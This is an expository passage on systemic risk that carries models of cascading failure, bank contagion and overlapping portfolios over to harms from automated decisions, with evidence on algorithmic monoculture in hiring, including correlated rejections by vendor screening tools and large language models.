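Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, made a similar comparison for coupled networks, using a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. In the abstract model, the grid was most robust with no coupling. In three more realistic versions, the communication network reports overloaded lines to a control centre, which reduces supply or demand before the lines fail. More coupling made the grid more robust in two of these versions, even when power cuts could disable parts of the communication network. It did harm in the third, where a power node failed as soon as its communication node did. Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic, because engineers design real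 systems to avoid such dependence.

Links can also reduce the risk of large cascades by spreading load. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models nodes that pass their load to their neighbours when they exceed their capacity. When the share of nodes with a link to a second network rose from 0.05 percent to 7.5 percent, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of the first network fell by 70 percent, because the second network absorbed some of the load. Beyond an optimal number, further links raised the chance again because they exposed the first network to more overloads from the second and increased the total load that the system could hold and later release. Adding links to protect one network may therefore enlarge the worst cascades in the system as a whole.

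In the hypothetical city, a data link between employers and the benefits office might pass on a false suspicion, but it might also start a payment in the week someone loses a job. A coupled-network model that leaves out the payments would count every such link as a danger. The model is a good choice only where nodes can't work without each other, and it has to include how links prevent failures.

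### Banks that own the same things

Shared exposure requires no links between banks. If ten banks own the same mortgage bonds and the bonds lose a fifth of their value, all ten record losses on the same day. Economists call this overlapping portfolios.

Fire sales can enlarge such losses. Suppose two banks have never lent to each other, but each owns 100 worth of the same bond and can absorb losses of up to 10 before failing. The first loses 8 on something else. Its lenders become worried and demand their money back, so it sells its bonds quickly, which pushes the price down by 12 percent. The second bank loses 12 and fails. This example combines shared exposure with a chain, because the common asset determines which banks are in danger and each forced sale can cause the next.

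Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) showed in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* that when banks each diversify to reduce their own risk, they may end up with similar portfolios and fail together. In a small example, two banks each invest 100, and a bank fails if it loses more than 25. There are two assets, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent of its value and a 2 percent chance of losing 70 percent.

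| Investments | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank buys a different asset | 12% | 1.4% |
| Each bank buys half of each asset | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Splitting the money makes each bank safer, because it can survive a moderate loss on one asset. But it also makes the banks identical, so whatever ruins one ruins the other. Diversification is worse for society here if two failures together do more than six times as much damage as one.

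Rare, severe losses can make diversification harmful. Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, found that this happened once about 2 percent of shocks came from a distribution with frequent extreme values. *Inefficient Diversification* describes a model in which selling assets in a hurry is costly, and diversification makes each bank less likely to fail but can make joint failures more likely. Banks may also choose to take the same risks if they expect the government to rescue them when many fail at once, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Too Correlated to Fail*.

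The obvious remedy, making banks differ, can increase systemic risk when banks lend to one another. Kobayashi (2012), in *Diversity among banks may increase systemic risk*, tested the remedy by adding loans between banks and applying Eisenberg and Noe's clearing rule. In the simulations without contagion, diversity reduced the expected damage when joint failures were especially costly. With contagion, the result reversed, and it was better for each bank to minimise its own risk. In the two-bank example, if either bank's failure always brought down the other, both would fail with a probability of 23 percent when they own different assets, against 5 percent when they own the same mix. Kobayashi simulated only five banks, all lending to one another, so the reversal may not hold in every system, but a regulator who overlooked the loans could choose a policy that increases the expected damage.

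### Many agents, one model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the idea of shared exposure to AI agents, systems that take actions instead of only making predictions. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. They consider a group of agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose model that firms adapt to many tasks. A faulty update to that model can affect every agent at once. They write the harm from agent k as

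L(k) = a(k) J + ξ(k),

where J is the shared shock, a(k) is how strongly it affects the agent (one, on average), and ξ(k) is the harm from the agent's own errors, with mean μ. The shock has size M and occurs with probability s. Otherwise J is zero.

As the number of agents grows, their separate errors average out to μ, but the shock doesn't average out. Nagaraj and Lee measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. If the worst cases are a fraction w of all cases, and the shock is no more common than that, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

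M s / w + μ.

Suppose a shared shock has a 1 percent chance (s) of adding a loss of 100 (M) to every agent, the average loss without it is 2 (μ), and expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases (w). The expected shortfall is then 22 per agent, compared with an average loss of 3. Adding another thousand agents would not bring it below 22, but removing the shared shock would bring it down to 2. This result follows quite directly from the assumption that one shock hits everyone. It doesn't establish how likely or how large such a shock is, and Nagaraj and Lee stress that all their own numbers are illustrative.

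The monograph treats contagion between agents separately from failures with a shared cause, and the two need different remedies. If each compromised agent compromises two others on average, a large outbreak reaches about 80 percent of the agents. Splitting them into ten isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to 8 percent of all agents, but it doesn't protect against a faulty update that reaches all ten groups.

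Agents can also fail together without sharing a model. If each agent adds half of its peers' average harm to its own, the total doubles. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when agents respond to one another more strongly under stress, some risk remains however many agents there are, even if their models differ and their errors are independent. They warn that a supervisor will struggle to distinguish such interaction from a hidden common cause.

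### Telling the three apart

With a shared cause, unlike the other two, the later harm would have happened without the earlier one. If a lender and then a landlord refuse the warehouse worker because of the same faulty entry in her credit file, the cause is shared, since the landlord would have refused her even if she had got the loan. If the landlord refused because she had fallen behind with her rent after failing to get the loan, the harm passed along a chain, and savings would have stopped it. The harm spreads through dependence if the benefits office can't pay anyone without a fixed address. Losing the flat then ends her payments however much she has saved, and she needs a substitute, such as permission to use a charity's address.

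| How harm travels | What one would observe | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Harm follows known links, and people with large enough buffers escape | A larger buffer or a cut link |
| Dependence | A node fails once it loses something it needs, whatever its buffer, and the failure may return to where it began | A substitute |
| Shared cause | The same kinds of people or institutions suffer, even without links between them | Repairing or replacing the shared part |

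The order of events is weak evidence that one harm caused the next. Someone who applies for a loan in March and a flat in June will get any refusals in that order, even if one faulty record caused both.

A forecaster who mistakes a shared cause for a chain will overestimate how much one harm causes another. Suppose lenders refuse 1,000 people, and landlords later refuse 300 of them. A forecaster who blames the lenders for all 300 would conclude that each refusal by a lender causes an average of 0.3 refusals by landlords. If landlords would have refused 250 of these people anyway, the lenders caused only 50 of the refusals, an average of 0.05. Emergency grants to everyone the lenders refused could then prevent at most 50 refusals by landlords, not 300.

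The opposite mistake leads to Kobayashi's problem. If four offices share a system that refuses 10 percent of people, all four refuse the same people. If they switch to four independent systems with the same refusal rate, hardly anyone is refused by all four, but 34 percent are refused at least once. The switch is a great improvement if people can cope with one refusal, but it more than triples the number in danger if one refusal is enough to start a chain.

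An analyst who treats dependence between networks as a chain will rely on buffers that don't help and may expect damage to rise steadily when a sudden collapse is possible. If they instead assume dependence where people have substitutes, they will forecast an unlikely sudden collapse and may decide to cut links that carry help.

For the city, the shared-exposure model is the best one to start with, because decision-makers there use the same credit score or vendor, and a refusal to one resident doesn't usually cause a refusal to her neighbour. A chain can then account for harms that the shared cause doesn't explain, and dependence can be reserved for the few things people can't replace, such as an address. The city could also see something like a fire sale. If the vendor's system rejects thousands of applicants at once, they will all apply to the few firms that still read applications by hand,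 which will lower everyone's chances there, including those of people the system never assessed.

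## Translating banks, debts and defaults into people and decisions

A modeller using any model of spread has to decide what the nodes are, what passes along the links and when a node has failed. In banking, law and accounting settle most of this, because a bank is a legal person with a published balance sheet, a debt is a contract and a default has a date. In the hypothetical city, the modeller has to choose these definitions, and different choices can lead to opposite forecasts.

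### People, households, groups or institutions

If each node is a person, a model can show whether the hiring system, the lenders and the landlords all turned down the same person, which matters a great deal for the claim about unrest. But it will exaggerate the danger to someone whose partner earns a wage, and it will miss the people who take on someone else's losses, as the cousin's household took on some of the warehouse worker's when she moved in.

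Using households instead captures shared savings and the effects on children, but hides which member the systems rejected. Households also split and merge during a crisis (the warehouse worker's changed within months), and network models handle this badly. *Systemic Risk in a Unifying Framework for Cascading Processes on Networks* (Lorenz, Battiston and Schweitzer, 2009) shows that many models of cascades, from riots to bankruptcies, are versions of one general model, but that model keeps the network fixed while failures spread.

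A model that treats each group as a single unit makes it easy to compare the minority with everyone else, but it can't show whether the same people are harmed repeatedly or different people are harmed once each. If four systems each reject 10 percent of a group of 10,000, the group's rejection rates are the same whether the systems all reject the same 1,000 people or reject 4,000 different people once each.

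Institutions are the natural nodes in a model that traces an error from office to office. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a testing company that used voice-recognition software to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a UK visa. The software flagged 97 percent of the recordings. Staff then declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government used the list to cancel thousands of visas. A model with institutions as nodes would trace this error well but record no failure, because the company and the government both kept operating. Hacker and colleagues distinguish harm that is the sum of many individual harms from the collapse of an institution's functions, and an institution-level model detects only the collapse.

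In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between bias in a model's outputs, in the decisions an organisation makes with them, and in society as a whole. They observe that the broader harms remain under-measured, so a modeller will find the most data on model outputs, which are the least informative about unrest.

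Data also influence the choice of nodes in finance. In a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, Duarte and colleagues ranked US firms by how far their failure could spread. They showed the ten largest broker-dealers as a single node to protect confidential data. For the city, it makes sense to treat each person as a node, let members of a household draw on the same buffer, and use institutions to explain where the links come from.

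### Data, consequences and shared models

A link can be data that one office passes to another, such as a fraud flag or a credit file. Even accurate data may do harm in their new setting. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* describes the SafeRent case, in which the applicants argued that a housing voucher guarantees the landlord's monthly rent. If so, a landlord learns much less from a poor record of repaying loans when the tenant has a voucher.

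Data also don't divide as they spread. Ten creditors of a failed bank share its shortfall, but ten agencies sent a fraud flag each receive the whole flag. Lorenz and colleagues draw this distinction for cascades in general. Some redistribute a fixed total of stress, while others, such as infections, have no fixed total because one case can lead to any number of others.

Other links are consequences, as when lost pay leads to rent arrears. These resemble debts more closely because they have a size and a delay, and because, unlike a false flag, they can be absorbed by savings.

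Finally, two decision-makers may use the same model. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor that tests job applicants with games, and found 42 models in use at more than one company and 142 pairs of employers with at least one model in common. Yet very few applicants applied to different employers that used the same model. A map of the employers would therefore show 142 links that affected hardly anyone. Applicants did carry their test results from one application to the next, because the vendor let them take the tests only once every 330 days. The modeller should treat shared models and shared test results as a common cause of the refusals.

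### Failure and buffer in each sector

The table sets out one possible translation for the city, with a bank in the top row for comparison.

| Node and sector | Shock | Failure | Buffer | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Bad loans | Can't pay its debts in full | Capital | Losses for creditors |
| Person, hiring | Rejected applications | No paid work for three months | Savings, a partner's wage, firms that read applications by hand | Missed loan and rent payments |
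| Person, credit | A lower score | No mainstream lender will lend | Cash, relatives who can lend | Costly borrowing, a worse tenant report |
| Person, housing | A bad tenant report | No home of their own when the lease ends | Notice period, relatives with a spare room | A change of address that the benefits office queries |
| Person, welfare | A fraud flag | No payment for a month | Savings, a caseworker who can correct the file | Rent arrears, new debts |

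The modeller invented the three-month and one-month periods. If changing three months to four completely changes a forecast, the forecast depends more on the cut-off than on the city.

Savings appear in more than one row, but a person can spend them only once. If the warehouse worker has 2,000 and uses it to cover three months without pay, she has nothing left when the benefits office stops her payments. A model that gives her the full 2,000 in each sector will make her look much safer than she is.

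Using averages can also understate harm. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount at stake. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to harm from AI agents and warn that its factors tend to rise together. Suppose half the city's residents have a 4 percent chance of a refusal that causes a loss of 10, and the other half have a 16 percent chance of one that causes a loss of 50, because they have no savings. Multiplying the average chance, 10 percent, by the average loss, 30, gives 3 per person, but the correct figure is 4.2.

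### Where harm stops behaving like debt

One bank's debt is another bank's asset, so an analyst can check one set of books against the other. If bank B pays bank C 20 less than it owes, C loses 20. When a landlord turns down a reliable tenant, her loss of a home isn't matched by a gain for the landlord, who may also lose a good tenant. There is no total against which to check the harm, so an investigator who adds up a lost job, a lost flat and worse health could count the same lost income three times or leave out most of the damage.

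The clearing rule also limits each loss, since a creditor can't lose more than it is owed. Harm to people has no such limit. In Hoffmann's visa case, people lost the right to stay in the country because of a language test result. Each failure can also create new harm. If a tenant falls 400 behind with the rent and the eviction costs her 3,000, most of the harm arises at the second step. Bankruptcy costs add to losses in a similar way, but they can't exceed the failed bank's assets.

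A default has a legal date, but many harms come in degrees. In one lawsuit that *Bridging Research Gaps* reviews, homeowners alleged that State Farm's software subjected Black policyholders' insurance claims to greater scrutiny, which can harm a family even if no claim is refused. In Arkansas, according to Hoffmann, an algorithm miscalculated the hours of home care for more than 19 percent of people in a disability programme. There is no particular day on which a shortage of care becomes a failure.

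Falling loan values also spread losses between banks before any default, so this mismatch is less serious than it looks. Glasserman and Young show that a consistent set of values exists in that case too. A modeller could treat hours of care similarly.

An equivalent of capital is harder to find. Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital works because losses have a common unit, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss wherever it arises, and money received later can make good money lost earlier. They conclude that AI agents have no equivalent. People have a partial one, since savings can cover rent. But getting a loan doesn't make up for losing home care in the way that a bank's gain of 10 on bonds makes up for a loss of 10 on mortgages. Putting the loan and the care on one scale requires an exchange rate, which Nagaraj and Lee say "hides a value judgement inside a constant". Later payment may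 not repair the harm either, since restoring care hours in Arkansas would not undo the months without them. A buffer may therefore help a person a great deal if it is in place before a failure, but very little if it arrives afterwards.

Banks also report their capital, so Duarte and colleagues could calculate their limit on contagion from public accounts and commercial data. Banking supervisors cap how much a bank can risk on any one borrower at 25 percent of its core capital, which they can do only because they know that capital. Nobody publishes comparable figures for residents, such as how many relatives would lend them a month's rent. Even the institutions may not know how much harm they are doing. In Arkansas, neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

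### Results that need only thresholds

The general model of Lorenz and colleagues compares each node's threshold with its fragility, which rises as its neighbours fail. One version is a model of bankruptcy. A firm starts with financial robustness r and loses a times the fraction of its partners that have failed, so it goes bankrupt when

fraction of partners failed > r / a.

In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of riots, people join once the fraction already rioting exceeds their personal threshold. If that threshold replaces r / a, the two calculations are identical, so robustness doesn't have to be an amount of money.

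The cascade model requires that another failure never helps anyone. Suppose this is true and failed nodes stay failed while the cascade runs, as in *Towards an Algebra for Cascade Effects* (2015), where a node changes colour for good once enough of its neighbours have. The modeller starts with the first failures and keeps adding nodes that have reached their thresholds. Later failures can't bring a node back below its threshold, so the order in which nodes are added doesn't change the final set of failures. For the same reason, a larger initial shock never produces a smaller cascade. Tipping points are still possible. These results hold for people as much as for banks, at least over a few months, before many of those affected recover.

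The numbers in a threshold model are harder to apply to people. In Gai and Kapadia's model, each bank divides a fixed amount of lending among its borrowers, so its threshold is the fraction of them that must default before it fails. A person's threshold may instead be a count, such as the number of rejections they receive. If each system independently rejects an applicant with a probability of 10 percent, applying to more systems raises the expected number of rejections but not the expected fraction.

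| Number of systems | Chance that at least half reject her | Chance that at least two reject her |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 18.7% |

Doubling the number of systems that assess a person cuts her risk to about a tenth if she gets into trouble when half of them reject her, but more than triples it if two rejections are enough. The modeller has to find out which rule is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs by sector. The fraction may matter more for someone who needs only one job, whereas every extra fraud investigation takes up time and money, however many offices don't investigate her.

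The condition that one firm's failure never helps another also does not always hold. Suppose firm A can survive only by collecting insurance on firm B's failure, and B survives if and only if A does. If A survives, so does B, so the insurance pays nothing and A fails. If A fails, so does B, so the insurance pays and A survives. Neither outcome is consistent, so there is no solution. *Impact of Contingent Payments on Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2018) shows that a single solution exists if, among other conditions, no firm speculates on another's failure.

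People can benefit from failures in more ordinary ways. When a landlord rejects one applicant, the flat is still free for another. An eviction may move a family up the list for public housing. Where such effects are large, the outcome depends on who applies first and how quickly help arrives, and a threshold model that omits these effects will forecast too much harm. The outcome also depends on how people organise and respond politically, which a model of unrest has to represent separately.

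### Results that need the books

The clearing rule still applies in part. In *Clearing Sections of Lattice Liability Networks*, Ghrist, Gould and colleagues (2025) extend it to obligations that have no common unit, such as several currencies, goods in a supply chain or permissions. They prove that a consistent outcome still exists as long as receiving more never leads a node to pass on less, but they don't prove that there is only one. They also assume conservation, meaning that what a node distributes must add up to what it had. They suggest that the framework could do without this rule in some cases, and a modeller of fraud flags would need to drop it, because an agency that passes on a flag also keeps it.

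For bank debts, Glasserman and Young get a unique outcome by assuming that a chain of debts leads from every bank to someone outside the network. Losses then drain away. With β, the largest share of its debts that any bank owes inside the network, at the European value of 0.43, a loss passes through about 1.75 institutions at most, on average, counting the one where it began. Their limits on contagion depend on this drainage. If each failure destroys a further γ for every 1 of shortfall, the limit holds only while

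(1 + γ) β < 1.

With β at 0.43, γ can be as high as 1.33. In the eviction example, a shortfall of 400 led to a further 3,000 in costs, so γ is 7.5 and the condition fails if β is above about 12 percent. Beyond that point the formula gives no limit, so finance's proof that contagion is small no longer applies, though the harm won't necessarily grow. The formula also covers only harm that can be expressed in money.

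So the finding that links add at most 1.75 percent to European banks' expected losses is no reason to think biased decisions are harmless. But the more alarming results don't carry over to biased decisions either. System-wide outbreaks in Gai and Kapadia's dense networks were rare only because each bank had spread its lending widely. If refusals add up instead of being diluted in this way, more links should make outbreaks more frequent. Ten quiet years in a densely connected city would then be some evidence against a cascade, and a forecaster couldn't dismiss them by pointing to the calm before the 2007 financial crisis. The panic after Lehman's bankruptcy also depended on lenders who could demand their money back within days, and most residents owe few debts of that kind.

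### Harms that are debts

Some biased or mistaken decisions create debts. If a benefits office wrongly concludes that it has overpaid someone and demands the money back, the claim has an amount and a due date, and the office records it as an asset.

Suppose the warehouse worker has 1,200 this month and owes 1,000 in rent, and the office wrongly demands 600. If she divides her money in proportion to the two claims, the landlord gets 750. If the office takes its 600 first, the landlord gets 600 and is short by 400. Extensions of the clearing rule cover both cases and can also be used to calculate whether the landlord then misses a mortgage payment. The financial models are best suited to debts like this, which they can handle with little alteration.

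Even in this example, the accounts leave out some of the harm. When the office takes its money first, it gains 600, the landlord loses 400 and the worker loses the 200 she would have had left. These changes add up to zero, so a measure of net losses would show no harm. If the office admits its mistake a year later and returns the 600, the repayment doesn't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

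A modeller can therefore use the clearing rule to predict arrears on rents, loans and benefit debts, and a threshold to predict who loses their home as a result. If the predicted arrears are wrong, they won't match the landlords' records, while a wrong threshold will show up when people lose their homes with arrears below it or keep them with arrears above it.

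## Measuring whether automated systems reject the same people

After deciding what counts as a rejection, a modeller can record who rejected whom in a table with a row for each person and a column for each decision-maker. The table shows how often the same people receive several rejections. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, call it a failure matrix. An audit of a single system covers only one column, so it can show that the system rejects too many people but not whether other decision-makers reject them too.

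### Comparing the overlap with chance

Suppose four systems each reject 20 percent of people. If their decisions are independent, the share whom all four reject is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or 0.16 percent. If the systems are identical, the share is 20 percent. In a city of 100,000 adults, that is the difference between 160 people and 20,000. The average is 0.8 rejections per person in both cases. Researchers speak of systemic exclusion when every decision-maker that controls access to a good rejects the same person.

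To compare markets with different rejection rates, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divide the observed share by the share expected under independence:

overlap ratio = share rejected by all / product of the rejection rates.

A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce. Four identical systems have a ratio of 125 if each rejects 20 percent of applicants, but only 8 if each rejects half. A ratio of 8 can therefore mean complete overlap in one market and very little in another, so investigators should also report the share of applicants that every system rejects.

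Bias against a group raises the ratio even if the systems have nothing else in common. Suppose the city's minority makes up 20 percent of residents, and each system rejects 40 percent of them and 15 percent of everyone else. The overall rejection rate is still 20 percent. If decisions are independent within each group, 2.6 percent of the minority are rejected by all four systems, compared with 0.05 percent of everyone else. A member of the minority is less than three times as likely as another resident to be rejected by a given system, but about 50 times as likely to be rejected by all four.

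### Shared data and shared models

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applied the term "algorithmic monoculture" to decision-makers that share one algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues extended it to systems that are similar, for instance because they were trained on the same data, and tested whether such sharing leads to more overlap in the people they reject.

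In one experiment, three models trained on US census records predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. Another experiment used 1,000 German credit contracts. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Sharing records generally increased the number of people every model got wrong, although the models' error rates barely changed. There were exceptions, partly because all the models fail the same person only rarely and the number of such people varies a lot from run to run. In the census data, the overlap in errors was much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, whose ratios stayed close to 1.

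Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on how much classifiers' mistakes overlapped. Bommasani and colleagues built classifiers that detected earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some based on the foundation model CLIP and some trained from scratch. They expected the classifiers based on CLIP to have more mistakes in common, but the ones trained from scratch had more. In a test with text, the overlap was greatest when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it. So if a bank and a landlord use software built on the same foundation model, they won't necessarily reject the same people.

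Toups and colleagues studied the outputs of nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon between 2020 and 2022. The systems recognised emotions in faces, understood spoken commands or judged whether a text was positive. On each of the eleven datasets, three competing systems failed together more often than chance would predict. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 percent. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed together 2.7 percent of the time, but they did so 12.9 percent of the time.

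These products are old now, but one finding may still hold. When a system improved, cases that both competitors got wrong made up 27 percent of those on which it could have improved, but only about 10 percent of the actual improvement. Better systems may therefore do little to help the people whom every system fails.

Human decisions overlap too. Toups and colleagues compared two skin-disease models with two dermatologists on 656 images and found that the dermatologists' mistakes coincided more than the models' did. The models' mistakes overlapped most for patients with the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' overlap hardly varied with skin colour. A city that replaced its clerks with software might therefore see less exclusion overall but more in one group.

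### Four million job applications

The best evidence from a deployed hiring system comes from pymetrics, a vendor that tests applicants with games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. On average, its algorithms recommended against 41.8 percent of applications. The researchers count these as rejections because employers with thousands of applicants rarely look at those the algorithms recommend against.

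Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were rejected for all four. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Of those who applied for ten, 4 percent were rejected for all ten, compared with about 0.02 percent by the same rough calculation. The study's baseline uses the rejection rates of the specific positions people applied for, and the observed overlap in rejections was significantly above it for every number of applications.

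Some of this excess may arise because people who are rejected keep applying. Most people in the data applied only once, and someone who finds a job early has no reason to apply for more, so the people with ten applications probably include many whom employers would have turned down anyway.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra overlap at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor. But the experiment was designed to make the fictitious applicants equally attractive, while real applicants differ in ways that many employers care about. Their rejections would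 probably overlap somewhat even if every employer used its own method, so the comparison probably exaggerates the vendor's effect.

The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only for positions connected to their earlier choices through other applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if rejections were independent. For most people, the vendor's models made the search longer but not hopeless. A longer search could still exhaust the savings of someone like the city's warehouse worker.

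The records also contain evidence of racial disparities. US regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the selection rates easily passed this test, at 52.5 percent for Black applicants and 58.3 percent for white applicants. But 10.6 percent of positions failed it, and those positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The study measured these disparities by position but measured repeated rejection for all applicants together, so its results don't establish that the people rejected everywhere were disproportionately Black.

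### Language models as recruiters

Employers now also use large language models, which can read applications without a vendor training a separate model for each job. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 of them. On one set of exam questions with four answer choices, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

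To estimate the effect on hiring, the team had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated a market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, compared with 75 percent if all firms had used the same model for the same job. Some of the 20 percent may have been a poor fit for the job.

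*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined the stage of training at which models come to agree on whom to reject. The researchers tested the base and post-trained versions of ten models from different developers. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. For each of 76 occupations, the researchers created ten vacancies with two applicants each and asked the models whom to interview. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and repeated each question 20 times. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

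Exclusion rose from 5.6 percent with the base models to 17.3 percent after post-training. If each model had been equally likely to favour either applicant, independently of the others, it would have been about 1 percent. Post-training made the models' choices depend more on how well an applicant matched the job, which an employer would count as an improvement, so most of the rise probably came from greater agreement about skills and experience.

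The bias that remained after post-training affected who was excluded. Exclusion rates ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across combinations of race, sex and age, and age explained most of the difference. The rate averaged 20.1 percent for older applicants and 14.5 percent for younger ones. The models tended to favour Black and female applicants slightly, so a forecaster who expected them to exclude the groups that human recruiters have traditionally disadvantaged would have been wrong about race and sex in this test.

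Neither experiment can provide an exclusion rate for a real labour market. When Bone and colleagues had the models rate applicants one at a time instead of choosing between two, exclusion after post-training was between 47 and 55 percent, depending on the group. The profiles were synthetic and much shorter than real résumés. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the change than for its size, because post-training increased exclusion under both designs.

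### Choosing the baseline

Even if all the employers reject the same people far more often than independent decisions would predict, shared software may not be the cause. Suppose a quarter of applicants lack experience that most employers want. Each of four employers rejects 70 percent of these applicants and 3.3 percent of everyone else, or 20 percent overall. If the employers otherwise decide independently, about 6 percent of applicants are rejected by all four. That is nearly 40 times the 0.16 percent predicted by multiplying the four overall rejection rates.

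*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that this problem affects published results. It reanalysed the exam data that Kim and colleagues used, with a baseline that allowed some questions to be harder than others. Most of the apparent excess agreement shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. Two models may give the same wrong answers mainly because the same questions are hard for both.

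But a baseline can also hide real overlap. An analyst has to estimate how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models appeared to have almost no excess agreement, because a question they all got wrong counted as hard. The agreement reappeared when other companies' models were added. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. If every lender in a city used the same biased score, an analyst with data only from those lenders might conclude that the rejected residents were just difficult cases.

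To forecast hardship, one needs the share of people whom every employer rejects, which is the same under any baseline. The baseline matters when predicting what would happen if the city replaced shared software. In the example with the experienced and inexperienced applicants, such a plan would help nobody because the employers didn't share any software.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic objection. Critics such as Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman worry that if all firms use one algorithm, an applicant it rejects will find no work anywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that firms still have to fill their vacancies. Suppose four firms have 200 jobs each and 1,000 people apply. With a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top 200. It turns down the person in 201st place, but the next firm hires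 them. When all four have finished, 200 people have no job. If each firm used its own ranking, 200 people would still be out of work, though they might be different people. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg made the same point in a 2024 model of matching markets.

One could object that shared screening software denies more people an interview. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can bring practice or confidence, but they think it is of little use to most people who don't get the job. Independent algorithms would also leave fewer people out if firms hired everyone above a fixed score, since an applicant would have several chances to reach it. Hedden and Raghavan grant this, but point out that it would require more jobs when the algorithms differ.

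They also consider whether a shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture of algorithms to shut out a whole social group. If one knows nothing about the algorithms, any given group is equally likely to be left out under either arrangement. A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than all 90 algorithms in a mixture are, but a person can also miss out without any algorithm ranking them low. Someone whom every firm ranks second gets nothing if each firm has a different favourite. A shared algorithm is worse if every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom. If none does, a shared algorithm can't shut out a whole group, but a mixture occasionally can.

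Hedden and Raghavan argue that giving more people a chance, as different algorithms might, is not necessarily fairer. Applicants differ in merit, so fairness may not require giving everyone a chance. Even if it does, a system that gives everyone some chance could be further from the fair distribution than one that gives some people none. A shared algorithm would leave out the same people year after year if its ranking never changed, but any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work. The same person can also lose repeatedly when firms use different algorithms. If one firm ranks three applicants A, B, C, the other ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice, then B misses out, and still misses out if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

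The argument about numbers seems right for jobs, at least while the number of vacancies doesn't depend much on the software. Hedden and Raghavan note a small exception, which is that firms may fail to fill some posts if they all pursue the same candidates. The argument also implies that the exclusion rates from the language-model experiments are weak evidence about unemployment, because they count interviews or preferences and don't account for firms moving down their lists when their first choices go elsewhere.

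Kim and colleagues simulated that process too, with 60 applicants and 30 firms that had one job each. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. A single model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. This would help people who can't apply widely.

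Employers may lose from sharing an algorithm even if the number of jobless people stays the same. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire one person each, and both may prefer a shared ranking that is more accurate than their own. Yet under certain conditions they would hire better people on average if each used its own ranking, because the second firm to choose would judge candidates independently instead of repeating the first firm's mistakes. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. But unrest depends on how particular people fare, and some can do badly even when total welfare stays high.

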